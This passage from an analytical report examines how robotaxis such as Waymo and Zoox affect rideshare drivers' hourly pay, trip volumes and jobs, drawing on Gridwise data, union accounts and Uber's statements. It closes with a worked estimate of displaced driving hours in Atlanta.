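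Robotaxis have a much larger share elsewhere. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, reports an estimate by the research firm YipitData that they take 15 percent of the value of bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix. Action Network's *Keep Georgia's Streets Human*, a petition to ban driverless cars in Georgia, puts Waymo's share of San Francisco's rides at 25 percent. Both San Francisco figures could be right if Waymo's rides are unusually short and cheap, since one measures the value of bookings and the other the number of rides, but YipitData's estimate doesn't support the petition's figure.

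### What has happened to drivers' pay

Most of the public evidence comes from Gridwise, a company that collects trip and pay data from drivers. Its records are better evidence than anecdotes, but the drivers who share their data may not be typical, and Gridwise benefits from publicity for its data. It has published three comparisons between cities with robotaxis and the country as a whole.

| Period | Measure | Cities with robotaxis | Nationwide |
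|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | +1.0% |
| Late 2025, against a year earlier | Trips per hour | −5.3% | Fell about half as fast |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | Hourly pay | Down in three of five | Up |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Platform's fee per trip | −13.8%, to $2.25 | +19.2%, to $3.54 |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Bonus per trip | +186%, to $1.43 | +41% |

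The 2025 pay figures appear in *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, published by The Rideshare Guy, a site for drivers. Quartz's *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy* gives the fall in trips per hour, and Gridwise Analytics (2026) compares it with the national trend. The last two rows come from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. According to that report, the comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market.

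That caution is justified, because the changes don't match the robotaxis' market share. The platforms' fee rate, the part of the rider's payment that Uber or Lyft keeps, fell 46 percent in San Francisco but 3 percent in Los Angeles, although robotaxis have about the same share of bookings in both. In Atlanta, where their share is far smaller, the rate fell 29 percent. Local competition between Uber and Lyft or changes in insurance costs could explain part of the difference.

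Whatever the cause, lower fees help drivers. In Atlanta the fee fell from 18.4 to 13.1 percent, so a driver now keeps 86.9 percent of a fare instead of 81.6 percent. If fares stayed the same, that would make up for about 6 percent fewer trips per hour, slightly more than the average fall across the five cities. A driver could therefore be right to report fewer passengers even if hourly pay had hardly changed.

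The effect on total earnings is less clear. In San Francisco, drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter in spring 2026 than two years earlier, possibly because some worked longer hours or because there were fewer drivers to share the passengers. In Los Angeles, Gridwise found that drivers had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*).

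The changes in hourly pay are fairly small in dollars. Drivers earned about $23 an hour nationally, according to Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025). A 5 percent cut would cost them $1.15 an hour, or nearly $2,400 a year for someone who drives 40 hours a week.

Forecasts are more speculative. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) argues that platforms such as Uber remain more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators. Tunca, who worked on the study, said in WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026) that a platform can attract more drivers by adjusting its commission, while a robotaxi company has to buy more cars. The lower fees in robotaxi cities are consistent with this. But platforms have this advantage because drivers pay for the cars, so a platform could do well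 while its drivers struggle.

Some of drivers' work will also be hard to automate. Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), pointed out that people easily forget what drivers do besides driving. For example, a passenger who needs help getting into the car still needs a human driver.

### What Uber says about drivers

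Uber acknowledged in a May 2026 policy paper that some drivers will inevitably lose work, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). Uber wants a long transition in which drivers and robotaxis share its app. That would suit the company, which needs drivers wherever robotaxis don't go and competes with Waymo's own app. Sellers argued in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (September 2026) that Uber had taken the union's side because of Waymo, not out of concern for workers.

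Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, has claimed that human drivers on Uber in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". Gridwise's data doesn't show whether he is right. Hourly pay in Austin fell in the year to July 2025, but lower fees may have raised it since. Khosrowshahi also said that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, partly to protect earnings. If so, existing drivers could earn more even as the total work for drivers shrinks. The losses would fall on people Uber never signed up, who don't appear in any earnings data.

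Austin and Atlanta were among Uber's fastest-growing US markets in late 2025, according to SQ Magazine's *Uber Statistics*. Robotaxis may have attracted new passengers, but the growth includes Waymo's trips, so it doesn't show that drivers had more work.

Uber also tells drivers that trip requests outside Waymo's area shouldn't be affected. This is probably too optimistic, since a driver who loses work in Midtown can go to Decatur and compete with the drivers there.

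### What drivers report

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo's launch. Liza Ramsey of the union told Axios that the union has no combined earnings data, only anecdotes and screenshots from members. She said higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs could also contribute. Fewer fares would fit Gridwise's finding on trips per hour.

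Some drivers report much larger losses. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half*, drivers said their earnings had halved in a year, and blamed the apps' pay algorithms as well as robotaxis. At a July rally covered by WSB-TV, the driver Bhupendra Chouhan said his income had fallen 40 percent since 2020, but Waymo didn't carry passengers in Atlanta until 2025. These drivers may well be describing their own earnings accurately, but a company with about 3 percent of trips can't have halved a typical driver's income. The largest city-wide fall in hourly pay that Gridwise reported was 6.9 percent.

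Groups in other cities are mostly warning about the future. Protesters in Philadelphia said Waymo could kill thousands of jobs there (WHYY, *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars*, 2026). Drivers' unions raised economic and safety concerns at a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Petersen, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, 2026). Such job losses are possible if fleets grow large enough, but no study has measured them yet.

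The Atlanta union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants for displaced drivers. At 4,400 rides a day, the fee would raise about $0.8 million to $1.6 million a year, or $29 to $57 for each of 28,000 drivers. That could retrain some of them but wouldn't replace much lost income. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million support fund, equal to at least 12 years of the fee at that volume. It is unclear how much of the fund would go to Atlanta.

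The union also wants robotaxis kept away from the airport, a cap on their numbers and more data from the companies. The request for data may be the easiest to meet, because the state already receives trip counts by county. But legislators would have to change the confidentiality rule, and the companies would have to count driverless trips separately.

### The jobs robotaxis create

Robotaxis still need people to look after them. Former Lyft drivers have taken jobs cleaning and servicing Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Zoox doesn't seem to have published how many of its more than 3,000 employees work in Atlanta, what they do or what they earn.

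| Work | Does it have to be in Atlanta? |
|---|---|
| Mapping streets and supervising test cars | Yes, but much of it comes before the public can ride |
| Remote assistance | No, although the federal exemption requires staff to be in the US |
| Recovering stranded cars | Yes |
| Cleaning, charging and routine repairs | Yes, or close by |
| Building the robotaxis | No, the factory is in California |

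By a rough estimate, these jobs would replace about a sixth of the hours that drivers lose if human drivers would otherwise have made every robotaxi trip. If they would have made only half of the trips, the share would be about a third. Waymo has one remote assistant on duty for about 43 cars. At 18 trips a day each, those cars make 774 trips, which would take human drivers about 387 hours at half an hour per trip. Keeping one assistant on duty around the clock takes 24 hours of work. Assuming that cleaning, charging and repairs take another hour per car, the new jobs add up to 67 hours a day.

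Some of the new jobs may be steadier or better paid than driving for Uber, but many drivers value choosing their own hours, which a depot shift doesn't offer.

### A worked example for Atlanta

Suppose Zoox has ten robotaxis in Atlanta and each makes 18 trips a day, as many as a Waymo does. Those 180 daily trips would be about 0.1 percent of the area's 140,000. Even if every passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber, drivers would lose 90 hours of work a day, or about 12 seconds per driver. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of the employees and guests are presumably riding just to try out the car.

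The next table assumes that Zoox opens to the public and that half its trips would otherwise have gone to human drivers. The figure of half is a guess, because no study seems to have measured the proportion in Atlanta. A survey asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled would give a better figure.

| Zoox cars in Atlanta | Trips per day | Share of area's trips | Eight-hour driving shifts lost per day |
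|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 30 | 540 | 0.4% | 17 |
| 105, its whole fleet in July 2026 | 1,890 | 1.4% | 59 |
| 400 | 7,200 | 5.1% | 225 |
| 800 | 14,400 | 10.3% | 450 |

An effect of around 5 percent would probably be visible in city-wide data, since Gridwise found a fall in trips per hour of about that size. Zoox alone would need about 390 cars to take 5 percent of drivers' trips if all its passengers would otherwise have ridden with those drivers, and about 780 if half would have. Both numbers are within the federal limit on vehicles. If metropolitan Atlanta has only 106,000 trips a day, the range falls to about 290 to 590 cars.

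Drivers compete with all the robotaxis in the city, so the combined fleet matters more to them than Zoox's alone. Waymo already makes about 4,400 trips a day. Another 145 cars from any company would bring the robotaxis' total to 7,000 trips a day, or 5 percent of the market.

Drivers who wait for passengers near Home Park could notice a change much sooner. If Zoox's service area accounts for 5 percent of metropolitan trips, it has about 7,000 trips a day. Twenty robotaxis open to the public could carry 5 percent of those trips.
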